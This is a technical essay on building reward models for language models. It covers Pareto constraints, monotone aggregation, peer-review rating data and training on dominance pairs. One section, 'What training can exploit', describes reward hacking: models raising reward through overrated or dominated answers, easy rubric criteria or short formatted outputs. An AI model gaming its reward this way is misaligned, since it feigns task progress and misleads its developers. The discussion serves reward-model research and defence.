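Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and measure how often violations occur. In their data, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted linear rewards to 500 such groups at a time, using 768 features per statement. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24 percent of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.7 percent of the pairs with a smaller majority. Their own method, which penalises the reward for each pair of either kind that it reverses, reversed 0.44 percent of the unanimous pairs and 1.72 percent of the others. When majorities form a cycle, this method ignores enough of them to break the cycle, but never ignores a unanimous pair. These figures describe the rankings used for fitting, so they don't show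 which reward would do better on new statements. They suggest that unanimity violations are uncommon in practice, and that linear Bradley-Terry reverses smaller majorities far more often.

In the three-answer example, a Pareto constraint fixes the problem and raises the loss by less than 1 percent. It requires non-negative weights, which come out as 0.22 for helpfulness and zero for correctness. Better data would also work. In all three comparisons, one answer is more helpful and the other more correct, so the data include no case where one answer is better on both. If the raters also compare (2, 4) with (1, 3), the unconstrained weights become about 1.5 and 1.7. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a related result for an idealised dataset in which the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Linear rewards then satisfy unanimity under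 suitable assumptions.

### What one pooled aggregator reveals about peer review

Kitch and Shah applied their mixture of isotonic and linear regression to 75,859 reviews of the 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Contribution accounted for 47 percent of the criteria's power to predict the overall rating, and presentation accounted for the least.

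One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to a paper's overall rating when the other two criteria scored 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. In peer review, a strong contribution is worth more if the work behind it is sound. A weighted sum can't express this dependence, and cross-validation selected the version of the model that wasn't regularized towards linearity. Hotel guests showed a different pattern, in which each extra star mattered less than the one before.

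Kitch and Shah then compared each overall rating with the one that the pooled aggregator predicted from the same reviewer's criteria scores. The median gap was 0.8 points, and 1 percent of reviews were more than 3 points away. They call this gap commensuration bias, but part of it comes from rounding, because reviewers can only give even overall ratings while the aggregator can return any value. If its predictions were spread evenly, a reviewer who followed it perfectly and rounded to the nearest level would still be half a point away on average.

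To estimate the consequences, they simulated a conference that accepts the 29 percent of papers with the highest average rating. Replacing every rating with the aggregator's prediction changed nearly 16 percent of decisions. Many papers are close to the threshold, so small changes in ratings can affect many decisions. In the same simulation, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would change about 30 percent of decisions. It is also unclear whether the original ratings were worse than the predictions. A reviewer may have marked a paper down for a flaw that none of the three criteria covers, and the aggregator would remove that judgement along with any bias.

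Kitch and Shah tested whether AI reviewers apply the same trade-offs every time, using about 27,800 reviews from each of two 2024 models. The reviews were of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, which also had human reviews. They measured inconsistency by the average squared error of the best monotone fit, as they had measured noise in the hotel data. They also measured how far each model's aggregator was from the human one.

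| Reviewers | Inconsistency | Squared distance from the human aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 5.157 |
| Humans | 1.251 | – |

Llama, a single model, was almost as inconsistent as thousands of different human reviewers. Its aggregator typically differed from the human one by more than 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 1 point for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's inconsistency may be low partly because it scored cautiously. It used a narrower range of criteria scores, and a reviewer who gives nearly every paper the same marks will look consistent.

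### One aggregator or several

Noothigattu and colleagues decided against fitting a separate function for each reviewer and then combining the functions, because each reviewer writes too few reviews. Pooling is often the only practical choice for reward models too, but pooled comparisons don't give every rater equal influence.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how pooled comparisons can underweight strong preferences. Suppose 70 percent of people value an option at 1, the other 30 percent value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average value is −2.3, so it makes the population worse off overall. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group chooses it 73 percent of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so it wins 51 percent of all comparisons and gets a positive reward. Changing −10 to −100 would make almost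 no difference, because the smaller group already almost never chooses the option.

For linear rewards and normally distributed differences between options, Aouad and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people with weaker preferences count more. Someone who is undecided on a pair contributes a variance of 0.25, while someone who is 99 percent sure contributes about 0.01.

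Their alternative, the sign estimator, minimises the number of comparisons that the reward model predicts wrongly, so the model matches the majority's choice on each pair wherever it can. This gives the same ranking as average utility if individual differences are symmetric, meaning that any pattern of deviations from the average is as common as its mirror image. To see why, let t be the difference in average utility between two options, and let d be a random person's deviation from it. The chance that this person chooses the first option is the average of σ(t + d) over d. Symmetry makes this chance one half when t is zero, and it rises with t, so the first option wins a majority exactly when its average utility is higher.

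Symmetry also rules out majority cycles, because average utilities can't form one. But symmetry is a strong assumption, and the example with the 70 percent majority violates it. In that example, the option still wins 51 percent of comparisons, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as Bradley-Terry. In the three-answer example, the estimator can't distinguish sensible weights from negative ones, because weights of (1, 0) and (−1, −2) both agree with every majority. A Pareto constraint would at least exclude the second pair.

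Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. It reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 degrees with Bradley-Terry to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It also compared well with methods that track individual users, although it doesn't need to know who made which choice.

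Knowing who made each choice makes it possible to correct for an uneven mix of raters, which neither pooled method can do. In the earlier example, separate aggregators for the lenient and strict raters score (3, 3) at 4 and 2, and (2, 2) at 3 and 1. Averaging the aggregators with equal weights gives (3, 3) a score of 3 and (2, 2) a score of 2, so the scores no longer depend on who rated which item, and the reversal disappears. By the averaging proof, this works for any number of monotone raters or groups.

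Finding enough ratings for each aggregator is difficult. Fitting one per group instead of one per rater requires fewer aggregators, and PAL's shared prototypes similarly reduce the number of comparisons needed from each user. A developer with only a handful of ratings per person could fit the same trade-offs to all raters and estimate one extra number for each rater's leniency. This would fix the example above, but not a dataset in which the raters who saw the best answers also had different trade-offs.

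## Testing whether the Pareto constraint helps or harms

Modelling who rated what removes some false reversals, but others can remain because of noise. A developer can remove these with a Pareto constraint. If raters' average preferences are monotone, a short geometric argument shows that the constraint cannot make the fit worse overall.

### Why projection cannot hurt a monotone fit

Suppose answer A dominates answer B, and their true scores are 3.4 and 3.0. A noisy fit gives A 3.2 and B 3.6. The nearest pair of scores that respects the Pareto order is 3.4 for both. Using that pair instead cuts the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.16.

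The general argument uses the fact that monotone functions form a convex set, since a weighted average of two of them is also monotone. Let s be the noisy fit, p the monotone function nearest to it, and g the truth. Everything on the straight line from p to g is monotone too. If the angle at p between the directions to s and to g were less than 90 degrees, a small step from p towards g would land on a monotone function closer to s, and p would not be the nearest. The angle is therefore at least a right angle, and so

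‖p − g‖² ≤ ‖s − g‖² − ‖s − p‖².

The squared error falls by at least the squared distance that the fit moves. In the example, the squared distance is 0.08 and the error falls by 0.24. The error falls a lot for a noisy fit with many reversals, but it doesn't change for a fit that is already monotone, because that fit doesn't move.

The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error on each answer. If the noisy fit scored A correctly at 3.4 and B too high at 3.6, projection would set both to 3.5, giving A an error of 0.1 and reducing B's error from 0.6 to 0.5.

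It also covers only true projections, such as isotonic regression, which projects the average rating of each combination of attribute scores, weighted by the number of ratings. It does not cover deleting a negative regression weight or training a monotone neural network.

Most importantly, the Pareto constraint requires the true reward to be monotone in the attributes. If each rater's reward is monotone, so is their average, provided the mix of raters doesn't depend on the item. But an attribute such as length can have an ideal point, beyond which more is worse. In that case, projecting a perfectly fitted model onto the monotone functions can make it less accurate.

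### Projecting the labels of a robot reward model

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proves this inequality for training labels and applies it to a reward model that watches videos of robots attempting tasks. GPT-5-mini supplied the labels. It scored the progress in each video and the answers to questions about the videos, both from 1 to 5, and it also compared videos in pairs and answers in pairs. Its scores contradicted its comparisons on 20.15 percent of pairs. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so the researchers kept them and edited the scores.

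The method uses the comparisons to order each group of items from worst to best, then runs isotonic regression on their scores in that order. Scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5 become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 5, which round to 1, 3, 3 and 5 and no longer contradict the order. Because the order comes from comparisons instead of attributes, this tests the geometry but not the Pareto constraint itself.

The proof applies before rounding, and rounding can undo the reduction in error. Suppose the correct ratings for two items are 1 and 2, but GPT-5-mini gave them 3 and 2. Projection sets both to 2.5 and lowers the squared error from 4 to 2.5. Rounding then raises both to 3, and the error becomes 5. Wang, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the extra error and expect it to be small.

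The reward models were tested on 7,030 examples with human labels. In the table, accuracy is the average of a model's performance on scores and on comparisons, and consistency is how well its scores agree with its own comparisons. The three trained versions share a base model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | 77.09 | 64.81 |
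| Trained without the scores that needed editing | 76.59 | 67.08 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the edited scores | 77.96 | 71.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.09 | 68.09 |

Only 6.6 percent of the scores were edited. Using the edited scores instead of the original labels raised consistency by about 7 points but accuracy by less than 1 point. With a base model twice the size, accuracy rose by only 0.25 points. Even that small gain may not come from the projection, because the final version went through an extra stage of training that no run applied to the unedited scores.

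An earlier robot reward model of the same size, RoboReward, reached 67.83. Most of the lead over RoboReward came from adding comparisons and questions to the training data, since the model with the original labels alone reached 77.09. Wang, Zhan and colleagues warn that if the comparisons are biased, the projection copies the bias into the scores.

### What training can exploit

Small errors in a reward matter more once a language model trains on it, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores high. Suppose an aggregator greatly overrates 1 percent of answers, all of them dominated. A comparison between two random answers rarely includes one of these answers. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the batch will contain at least one overrated answer 63 percent of the time.

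An aggregator's score can also fall everywhere as ratings rise, as in the linear fit that gave both helpfulness and correctness negative weights. On a scale from 0 to 4, that fit gives its highest score to an answer rated 0 for both. A monotone aggregator can't give an answer a higher score for getting worse on both attributes.

*Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026), a paper from outside reward modelling, compares networks with and without built-in monotonicity, all trained to approximate functions known to be monotone. On inputs like the training data, even the networks without the constraint almost never violated monotonicity, because they had learned it from the data. The paper concludes that the guarantee is valuable for the unfamiliar inputs that an optimiser generates as it searches. A language model in training is an optimiser of this kind, and its answers drift away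 from the ones people rated.

The constraint stops only exploits in which a dominated answer scores higher than one that dominates it. Suppose a rubric gives a critical criterion a weight of 3 and four easy ones a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets only the critical criterion gets 3, and an answer that meets only the easy ones gets 4. Neither dominates the other, so the Pareto order allows the second to score higher. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies letting easy criteria make up for a missed critical one as a cause of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can raise any single-number reward by improving on one quality while declining on all the others.

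This can happen even when every component of the reward is sound. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to fixed weighted sums, which steer training towards whichever component is easiest to improve. In one of its experiments, answers became much shorter, which suggests that the model had learned to give short answers in the required format because these earned enough reward.

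### Errors beneath the aggregator

A monotone aggregator also passes on any errors in the predicted attribute scores. Suppose answer A really is one point more correct than answer B and equally helpful, and the correctness predictor's error on each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the predictor scores B higher than A about 8 percent of the time. Counting violations doesn't reveal these mistakes, because the aggregator respects the order of the predicted scores.

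Training makes such mistakes more common, because text that the correctness predictor wrongly rates highly gets more reward. An unconstrained aggregator could learn to guard against this by giving low scores to answers whose predicted scores are implausibly high on every attribute, but a monotone one must score them at least as high as any answer they dominate.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that standard reward models are easy to exploit because their dense internal features let them rely on spurious correlations, and it proposes a non-negative model instead. This may well help, but non-negativity there is a different requirement from the Pareto constraint, because internal features, unlike rated attributes, have no agreed better direction. For rated attributes, the more direct remedy is to improve the predictors, for example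 by training on ratings and comparisons together, as in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*.

### Does monotonicity cost accuracy?

The best-known evidence against the constraint predates language-model rewards. In *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009) compared five ordinal classifiers, which use the order of classes such as poor, fair and good, with three non-ordinal ones on fifteen real datasets. The ordinal classifiers had no meaningful statistical advantage over the non-ordinal ones. Those that guaranteed monotone predictions had no such advantage even over a majority-based classifier, a baseline that predicts the most common class.

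This is a poor result for the monotone algorithms. However, Ben-David and colleagues summarise it only as a lack of advantage, without giving a loss in percentage points, so their summary doesn't show how much the constraint harms performance. Fifteen datasets are also too few to reliably detect a modest difference. In a simple sign test, one method must win on at least 12 of the 15 to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. A method that would win on two thirds of all such datasets would pass that test only about a fifth of the time.

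Later work is more favourable, though much of it makes different comparisons. *Ordinal regression methods* (2016), a survey with its own experiments, discusses a study that found no meaningful advantage for ordinal classifiers, and argues that methods designed for ordered classes can do better. But a method can use the order of the classes without requiring predictions to rise with the attributes, so this is little evidence about monotonicity.

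Kotłowski and Słowiński come closer to a controlled test. They generated data from monotone functions with five classes, then gave some of the 1,000 training items wrong labels. They trained each of four standard classifiers twice, once on the noisy labels and once after replacing them with the nearest monotone labels. Across 64 combinations of classifier, noise level and number of attributes, the replacement never increased the average error. The table shows the results for C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm. Noise is the average error of the best possible classifier.

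| Noise | Attributes | Error, original labels | Error, monotone labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.464 | 0.454 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.795 | 0.711 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.162 | 1.152 | 0.9% |

This is what the projection argument predicts. Noise creates false reversals for the constraint to correct, and extra attributes leave fewer comparable pairs where reversals can occur. The researchers made the ground truth monotone, so the experiment can't show what happens when it isn't.

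They also tried isotonic classification, which is closely related to isotonic regression, by itself on eight real datasets. It had the lowest or tied for the lowest error on seven. They had picked datasets where background knowledge suggested a monotone relationship, and the methods they compared it with differed from it in more than the constraint.

In two comparisons from 2026, monotone constraints did not measurably harm prediction. *R&F-Inventory* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the audience of advertising campaigns, tests models on higher prices and longer schedules than those in their training data. Models with explicit monotone constraints made smaller errors than unconstrained ones. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) compares a monotone model of event sequences with the better of two unconstrained ones in five settings. It uses AUC,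 the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The differences in AUC ranged from −0.0004 to +0.0023.

A simpler monotone model in the same experiments scored lower in one setting, 0.812 against 0.840, because it ignored how recent each event was and recency mattered there. Someone who tested only this model might have blamed monotonicity for a loss caused by missing information.

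How the constraint is enforced can also affect accuracy. *Enhanced Random Forest Algorithms for Partially Monotone Ordinal Classification* reports that making random forests monotone introduces bias, and that a method which reduces this bias is more accurate. Some of the poor results from older algorithms may therefore be due to how they enforced the order. On balance, the evidence suggests that the constraint does little harm where the true relationship is monotone, and helps most when labels are noisy and there are few attributes. The evidence doesn't show that the constraint is similarly harmless where the true relationship isn't monotone.

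### How the constraint does harm

The constraint does the most direct harm when higher ratings on an attribute mean a worse response, or when the attribute has an ideal level beyond which more is worse. It also lowers predictive accuracy when an omitted attribute or an uneven assignment of raters causes the reversals. In those cases it may still improve the reward, as with the rambling answers, so a loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that the constraint is harmful.

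A constraint that treats verbosity as good would also forbid useful corrections, such as ArmoRM's adjustment for length bias in its predicted scores.

Sometimes an attribute is good only in combination with another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents GEAR, a method that uses such dependencies between rubric criteria. GEAR reduces credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong, and penalizes omitting a medical disclaimer only if the answer gives clinical advice.

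Suppose giving advice adds 1 point and omitting the disclaimer subtracts 2. For an answer with no disclaimer, a plain weighted sum is −2 without advice and −1 with advice. GEAR's reward is 0 without advice and −1 with advice, so a higher score for advice lowers the reward. This breaks the Pareto order on the judge's scores, but a designer who cares about safe advice would want that. Merging the two criteria into "gives clinical advice with a suitable disclaimer" would make a monotone aggregator workable again.

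Lv and colleagues changed only the aggregation rule and trained a model with each version. The average score over three benchmarks rose from 66.4 with the plain sum to 72.6 with GEAR for one base model, and from 66.6 to 73.9 for another. The rule for combining criteria clearly matters. But much of what GEAR does, such as reducing credit when a prerequisite fails, is monotone, so we can't attribute the gain to the parts that aren't.

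Sparse data cause a different kind of harm. Suppose five equally helpful answers have correctness scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each gets one rating. The ratings are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 2. Isotonic regression keeps the 1 and replaces the other four with their average, 2.75. If the true scores were 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, this would cut the total squared error from 7.5 to 2.25. However, because of one generous rating, the fitted reward no longer increases as correctness rises from 1 to 4.

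A flat region is still better than a reward that peaks at a correctness of 1, but it gives training no signal for improving answers within that region. Mixing in a weighted sum, as Kitch and Shah do, restores some slope. More ratings of the best answers would also help.

### Constraints worth having for their own sake

There are ethical reasons to want a monotone model, as well as accuracy. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, argue that some inputs should never count against a person, regardless of the patterns in the data. Deontological ethics is based on rules instead of outcomes, and their rules include not penalising good attributes and favouring the less fortunate when all else is equal.

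In one of their examples, a neural network trained on 19,064 law students uses undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, an admissions test, to predict who will pass the bar exam. Among applicants with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5, which breaks the rule against penalising merit. Even with only two attributes and thousands of examples, some combinations were rare enough for the network to fit noise.

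They then trained the same additive model, with one curve per attribute, with and without constraints. The law school and credit rows show test accuracy in percent, and the funding rows show AUC.

| Task | Attributes | Constrained attributes | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | 94.89 | 94.97 |
| Credit card default | 2 | 1 | 81.55 | 81.60 |
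| Credit card default | 24 | 6 | 82.02 | 80.86 |
| School funding proposals | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding proposals | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

These are the like-for-like comparisons that most of the other studies lack. Four of the five show almost no change in accuracy, but the larger credit model lost 1.16 percentage points. Wang and Gupta attribute this loss to the randomness of the sample, because accuracy on the training data barely changed. That seems doubtful. The test set had about 6,000 customers, so the constrained model got roughly 70 more of them wrong. Sampling error in the test set would easily explain that difference only if the two models had given different predictions for more than about 1,200 customers, a fifth of the total.

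The constraint in that model stops it from penalising people who pay their bills sooner. Without the constraint, the two-attribute version predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind than among those two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples involved people three or more months behind, so the pattern was probably noise. A lender might accept some loss of accuracy to prevent such predictions.

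Test accuracy can mislead when the constraint is imposed for ethical reasons. If biased raters supplied both the training and the test labels, a model that copies their bias will look more accurate. Wang and Gupta therefore accept that a constraint imposed on principle may lower measured accuracy. A developer could similarly argue that an answer should never lose reward for being less harmful, all else being equal, even if some raters prefer the harmful version. This argument applies to attributes where policy determines which direction is better, but it doesn't justify constraining length or humour, where the model is supposed to learn raters' tastes.

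The rule also applies only when all else is equal, so a monotone model can still give a disadvantaged group lower scores on average if the group differs on other inputs. In the funding example, the constraints reduced the largest such gap between poverty levels from 0.0070 to 0.0002 with two attributes, but only from 0.0075 to 0.0026 with 28.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained the same flexible aggregator for a language-model reward with and without the Pareto constraint, changing nothing else. Taechoyotin and Acuna came close in a small refit of their peer-review reward, but they changed more than the constraint. Kitch and Shah compared only monotone models.

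In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, using pairs of answers in which one dominated the other on correctness and length of reasoning. When they ordered the pairs by total reward instead, accuracy on 597 questions fell from 64.99 to 61.81 percent. The total was an equal-weight sum, which is monotone, so both versions respected the Pareto order. The experiment therefore tested the effect of also ranking incomparable pairs, rather than the effect of the Pareto constraint.

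A direct test would need to avoid several traps, and the most obvious is the headline number. With five independent attributes and no ties, one pair in sixteen is comparable. If an unconstrained model misorders 5 percent of those, the constraint directly corrects

1/16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 percent of all pairs. On a benchmark the size of RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, that is about nine. If the two models also disagreed on other pairs, so that 2 percent of all pairs changed, the test would need about 8,200 pairs before a net gain of 0.3 points stood two standard errors above zero. Among the 187 or so comparable pairs, the same nine corrections are a gain of five points.

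Even that assumes that raters agree with the Pareto order and that the constraint produces a strict ranking. Isotonic regression, however, usually turns a reversal into a tie. If a tie counts as half right, the overall gain is only about 0.16 points. But if two attributes are as closely correlated as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2, about 89 percent of pairs would be comparable, and correcting 5 percent of those would affect more than 4 percent of all pairs.

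A developer could run the test as follows:

1. Hold out whole prompts. The same raters often judge several answers to a prompt, so a random split of answers lets their leniency leak into the test.
2. Fit one flexible aggregator with and without the constraint, using the same data and the same procedure for choosing settings. Do this once with human attribute ratings and once with predicted ones, because only the human ratings separate the aggregator's errors from the predictors'.
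3. Report accuracy on comparable and incomparable pairs separately. The constraint can change both, since pooling two answers' scores may move them past a third that is incomparable with either. Xu and colleagues track the share of incomparable pairs among pairs without ties, which is worth reporting alongside.
4. Count the violations in the unconstrained fit, and ask new raters to judge a sample of those pairs without showing them the attribute scores. If they mostly choose the dominated answer, the constraint is wrong about something.
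5. Repeat the fit with, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 ratings. Violations caused by noise should become rarer as ratings accumulate, while those with a systematic cause will persist.
6. Remove the constraint from one attribute at a time. If accuracy on comparable pairs rises when length is free, length probably has an ideal point.
7. Use both aggregators to choose the best of many new answers, and have people compare the winners. Accuracy on ordinary pairs can't reveal what training would exploit.

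The test should also include a soft penalty as a middle course. Instead of forbidding reversals, the developer adds a cost for each one to the fitting loss:

μ × Σ max(0, f(y) − f(x))², summed over pairs in which x dominates y.

Take A and B again, with A rated 3.2 and B rated 3.6 by n raters each. If the loss adds up the squared errors, the best fit leaves B ahead by

0.4 × n / (n + 2μ).

With μ = 10, the lead is 0.02 after one rating of each answer, 0.13 after ten and 0.39 after a thousand. The penalty suppresses a reversal based on a few ratings but allows one that many ratings support. This suits a developer who believes that an attribute is monotone but isn't certain. If the developer holds the rule on principle, the penalty is a poor fit, because the rule shouldn't weaken as biased ratings accumulate. The penalty also leaves small reversals that training can exploit.

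Soft penalties have worked reasonably well elsewhere. Ben-David (1995), in *Monotonicity Maintenance in Information-Theoretic Machine Learning Algorithms*, built decision trees with a criterion that weighed monotonicity alongside error, and greatly reduced violations without losing accuracy. *Constraint-Bound Agnostic Bayesian Optimization* (2026) checked 10,000 pairs of predictions per problem. A soft penalty raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 100 percent on two difficult engineering-style problems and did no noticeable harm on three where the model was already monotone. The share fell slightly on another problem, so the effect of a penalty needs checking too.

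The pattern of failures usually indicates what to change:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Violations fade as ratings accumulate | Noise | Keep the constraint or collect more ratings |
| Most raters prefer the dominated answer, and the reversals follow one attribute | The attribute has an ideal level or points the wrong way | Convert the attribute or free it from the constraint |
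| Reversals appear in the pooled ratings but not within any one rater's | Uneven assignment, or raters who use the scales differently | Estimate each rater's leniency and assign items at random |
| Reversals persist within raters and disappear once they score another quality | An omitted attribute | Record the attribute and refit |
| A higher score helps in some contexts and hurts in others | Criteria that depend on each other | Merge the criteria or let the aggregator use the context |
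| Many answers of different quality get the same score | Sparse data and pooled ratings | Mix in a weighted sum and rate more of the best answers |
| No violations on predicted scores, but people prefer the answer that lost | Errors in the attribute predictors | Improve the predictors and check them on new answers |
| Training sacrifices one important attribute for several easy ones | A bad trade-off between incomparable answers | Change the weights or make the attribute a requirement |
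| The constraint leaves overall accuracy unchanged | Few comparable pairs, or few violations among them | Report comparable pairs separately and test the selected answers |

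## Leaving conflicting options unranked

An aggregator has to put even incomparable options in some order. A developer could instead keep only the Pareto order. If answer A is better than answer B on every attribute, A ranks above B. If A is better than answer C on some attributes and worse on others, the two stay unranked until someone has a reason to choose between them.

### Letting raters call a pair incomparable

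Most comparison data force raters to choose, and developers commonly treat indecision as an error and discard the pair. Drago, Mussi and colleagues argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) that indecision is informative because it shows where two goals conflict. They cite experiments by Tversky and Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted. Costa-Gomes and colleagues later found that people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

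Drago and colleagues therefore give raters four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. A rater who prefers A to B and calls A and C equal should also prefer C to B, but this doesn't follow if she calls A and C incomparable.

Their model extends Bradley-Terry by giving each option a separate utility on each of d objectives. The developer fixes d, and fitting determines the utilities. Each label gets a score that depends on how far the first option leads on each objective:

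- first better: half the sum of the leads;
- second better: minus half the sum of the leads;
- equal: a constant, α;
- incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of the leads) + β.

A label's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the total of the four exponentials. The standard deviation is large when the first option is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. With two objectives, and with the values from the paper's simulation (α = 1, β = 0, γ = 0.5), the model gives these probabilities:

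| Leads of the first option | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 81% | 0.2% | 11% | 8% |
| −2 and 4 | 19% | 3% | 19% | 59% |
| 0 and 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |

The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of conflict, because it also rises when an option is far ahead on one objective and tied on the rest. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ makes a clear preference more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option dominates. With four or more objectives, as in HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, no γ can do this and also make "incomparable" the most likely label in every severe conflict.

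Real raters might also choose "incomparable" because the question is ambiguous, or because they don't know which answer is correct. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this but model only conflict between objectives.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the difference between two scores, so for a linear reward, any low point that training reaches is the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that incomparability labels rule this out in other models as well as their own.

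They place four requirements on any model of the labels. If one option's lead grows without limit on every objective, a preference for that option must become the most likely label, whichever option leads; this accounts for two of the requirements. If the utilities are equal, the most likely label must be "equal". If each option's lead grows without limit on different objectives, the most likely label must become "incomparable". With two or more objectives, no model that meets all four requirements has a loss that is convex in the utility difference for every label.

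To see why, suppose that one option leads by x on the first objective and trails by x on the second. "Incomparable" must be the likeliest label when x is hugely positive or hugely negative, and "equal" must be the likeliest when x is zero. The loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its probability. Now assume that all four losses are convex:

1. A convex function that levels off at both ends must be flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, at every x. This is more than a quarter, because it is the largest of four probabilities at the ends, and less than half, because "equal" exceeds it at zero.
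2. "Equal" must fade to nothing at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at either end, convexity would make it no likelier at x = 0 than at that end, where it is below p.
3. At each end, the two preference labels therefore share 1 − p, which is more than half. Each must stay below p, so neither can fade to nothing, and both must be flat as well.
4. With the other three labels flat, "equal" must also be flat, at zero. But it had to be the likeliest label at x = 0, which is a contradiction.

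In practice, training can settle on a local solution, which no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. For linear utilities, Drago and colleagues bound the gap between the true and fitted label probabilities. At the best solution, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The bound for a local solution has an extra term, proportional to how often raters answer "incomparable", which more data doesn't remove. Since these are upper bounds, the actual error at a local solution may be much smaller.

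With two objectives, solving a series of convex problems finds the best solution, but how to do this efficiently with three remains an open question. The lack of convexity matters less for neural reward models, because their loss is not convex in the network's parameters even with ordinary comparisons.

### What the labels can recover

Even a perfect fit may not identify the separate objectives, because the label probabilities depend only on the sum of the leads and their standard deviation. With three objectives, leads of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, so they produce the same label probabilities. Yet one option dominates the other in the first case, while the two are incomparable in the second. Rotating the utilities of every option in the same way turns one case into the other without changing any label's probability, so more comparisons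 cannot help distinguish them.

With two objectives, the labels leave open only which objective is which and how large the conflict between them is.

This ambiguity affects the search for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. A standard way to find such policies is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, then repeat with other weights. Drago and colleagues prove the following for a model that reproduces the true label probabilities:

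- With equal weights, the learned objectives always lead to the same policies as the true ones.
- With two objectives, every policy found this way is optimal for some weighting of the true objectives. Some of the true trade-offs may be missing, however, if the developer misjudges the size of the conflict.
- With three objectives, weights close to equal give Pareto-optimal policies. At the extremes, another policy could be better on all three objectives by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

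They describe the guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives.

In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, the model closely recovered two objectives from 5,000 comparisons, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row. When the researchers added a third, avoiding obstacles, the learned versions of the other two included part of the obstacle penalty. The simulated rater followed the model exactly, and the paper includes no test with people.

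Attribute ratings avoid the ambiguity because each rating belongs to a named attribute. A developer can use these ratings to calculate which options dominate which, without asking raters for a fourth label.

### Training only on dominance

GPDPO, the method that Xu and colleagues used to train language models to call software tools, calculates dominance in this way. It builds on GD²PO, a method that samples several responses to a prompt and discards any that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Suppose four responses have these rewards:

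| Response | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.6 |

The averages are 0 and 0.6, so GD²PO discards the first three responses and learns only from the least correct one. But response 1 dominates response 2, and response 3 dominates response 4. GPDPO adds a loss that raises the probability of the dominating response in each pair relative to the dominated one. The loss excludes the other four pairs because they are incomparable.

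In a GD²PO training run with two rewards, 88 percent of the discarded responses dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in their group. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the groups from 4 responses to 64, the filter's decision changed for 16 percent of the responses they tracked.

Most of the recovered pairs involve a tie. Xu and colleagues counted 52,421 dominance pairs that included a discarded response when they allowed ties on some rewards, but only 6,374 when they required every reward to improve. Training with the stricter rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. However, 29,229 of the 52,421 pairs, more than half, tied on correctness and differed only in length. The length reward rises with the number of words of reasoning, up to 512, so these pairs would have taught the model only to reason at greater length, which helps only if longer reasoning is better.

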